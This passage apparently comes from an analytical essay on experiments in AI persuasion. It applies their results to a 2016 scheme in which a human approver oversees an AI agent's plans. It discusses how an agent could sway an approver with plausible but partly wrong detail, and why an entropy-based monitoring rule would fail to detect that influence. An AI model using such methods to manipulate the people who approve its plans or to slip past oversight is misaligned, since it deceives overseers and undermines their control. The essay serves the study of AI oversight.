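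The researchers tried several ways of tailoring the model to the individual. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's first rating and their short written explanation of it. In others, they trained models on data that also included nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes did, and no method added more than 1 point.

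| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.32 |
| The same program, added to companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

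The rows come from different sets of models, so small differences between them mean little. But the gain from tailoring is only about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. If designers had withheld the personal information and changed nothing else, nearly all the influence would have remained.

This considerably weakens the premise for political persuasion, but it doesn't show that a detailed model of a person would be useless. The profiles contained an opinion, a short explanation and a few facts, far less than the accurate simulation Benson-Tilsen feared. An agent that could test a thousand sentences on a copy of the approver might gain much more than half a point, but no experiment has measured that.

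At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and a program chose one. The program had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind, so the results don't show that a model can persuade without any knowledge of people. The program is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, made from data about other people. It raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of an older version of GPT-4o, a much larger system. At least for the open models, knowledge of other people increased persuasion several times as much as knowledge of the individual did.

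A language model already has most of that general knowledge before the predictor can veto anything, so the 2016 limit would come too late to withhold it.

### Persuasion by facts

The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This instruction beat the psychological techniques. Two of these, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on long, personal conversation), did worse than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of such claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across all the conditions.

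This result is a problem for the 2016 scheme. An agent that uses facts about cancer drugs to argue for a plan needs to know about those drugs, and the scheme lets it think freely about them. P would see little reason to veto a simulation of how a drug binds to a protein, but the agent could later use the simulation's output to make a weak plan more convincing.

In the experiments, the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. The greater danger for an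 approver is therefore not a clever lie but more plausible detail, some of it wrong, than anyone has time to check.

### Against skilled people

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade as a job or a sport. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers again instructed the AI models to supply information.

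The AI models' strongest opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. They beat the winners of a persuasion tournament among ordinary people by 5.6 points, and people not selected for any skill by 8.2 points. In a separate study with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

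Among people who had at first opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI model, about 16 points more than human persuaders achieved. A prediction of one person's answer based only on this rate would be about as uncertain as a coin toss. Moving the chance of a yes from 32 to 48 per cent raises the entropy of the estimate from 0.90 to 1.00 bits, so a rule that looks for falls in entropy would not detect this influence. An agent can evidently gain a lot of influence while its predictions of individuals stay poor.

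The effect is probably smaller for an approver than for the participants in these two projects. Most of them were paid volunteers, and the political questions had no answer they could look up. A scientist reviewing a trial plan has expert knowledge, can ask colleagues and can take a month to decide. There is weak evidence that knowledge helps, since the AI models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The figures are evidence that a model can influence people without a profile of them, but they don't estimate how often an approver would be fooled, because neither project tested whether a model could get someone to accept a worthless plan.

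The 2026 experiments also tested limits on a model's speed and reply length, rather than on its knowledge. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI models answered almost at once with 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI model to the debaters' pace and length and compared it with 43 of the debaters, who had since had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead of 4.1 points disappeared.

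The restriction reduced the AI's effect on people by 4.2 points, roughly ten times what tailoring had added in the 2025 experiments. Limiting how much and how fast an agent can write might therefore protect an approver more than hiding personal details from the agent would. A simple program can enforce such a limit without measuring logical information. However, the restricted model still moved people by about 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted one. The limit would also make the agent less useful, because a plan for a cancer trial needs far more than the fifty words that may be enough for a point about tax policy.
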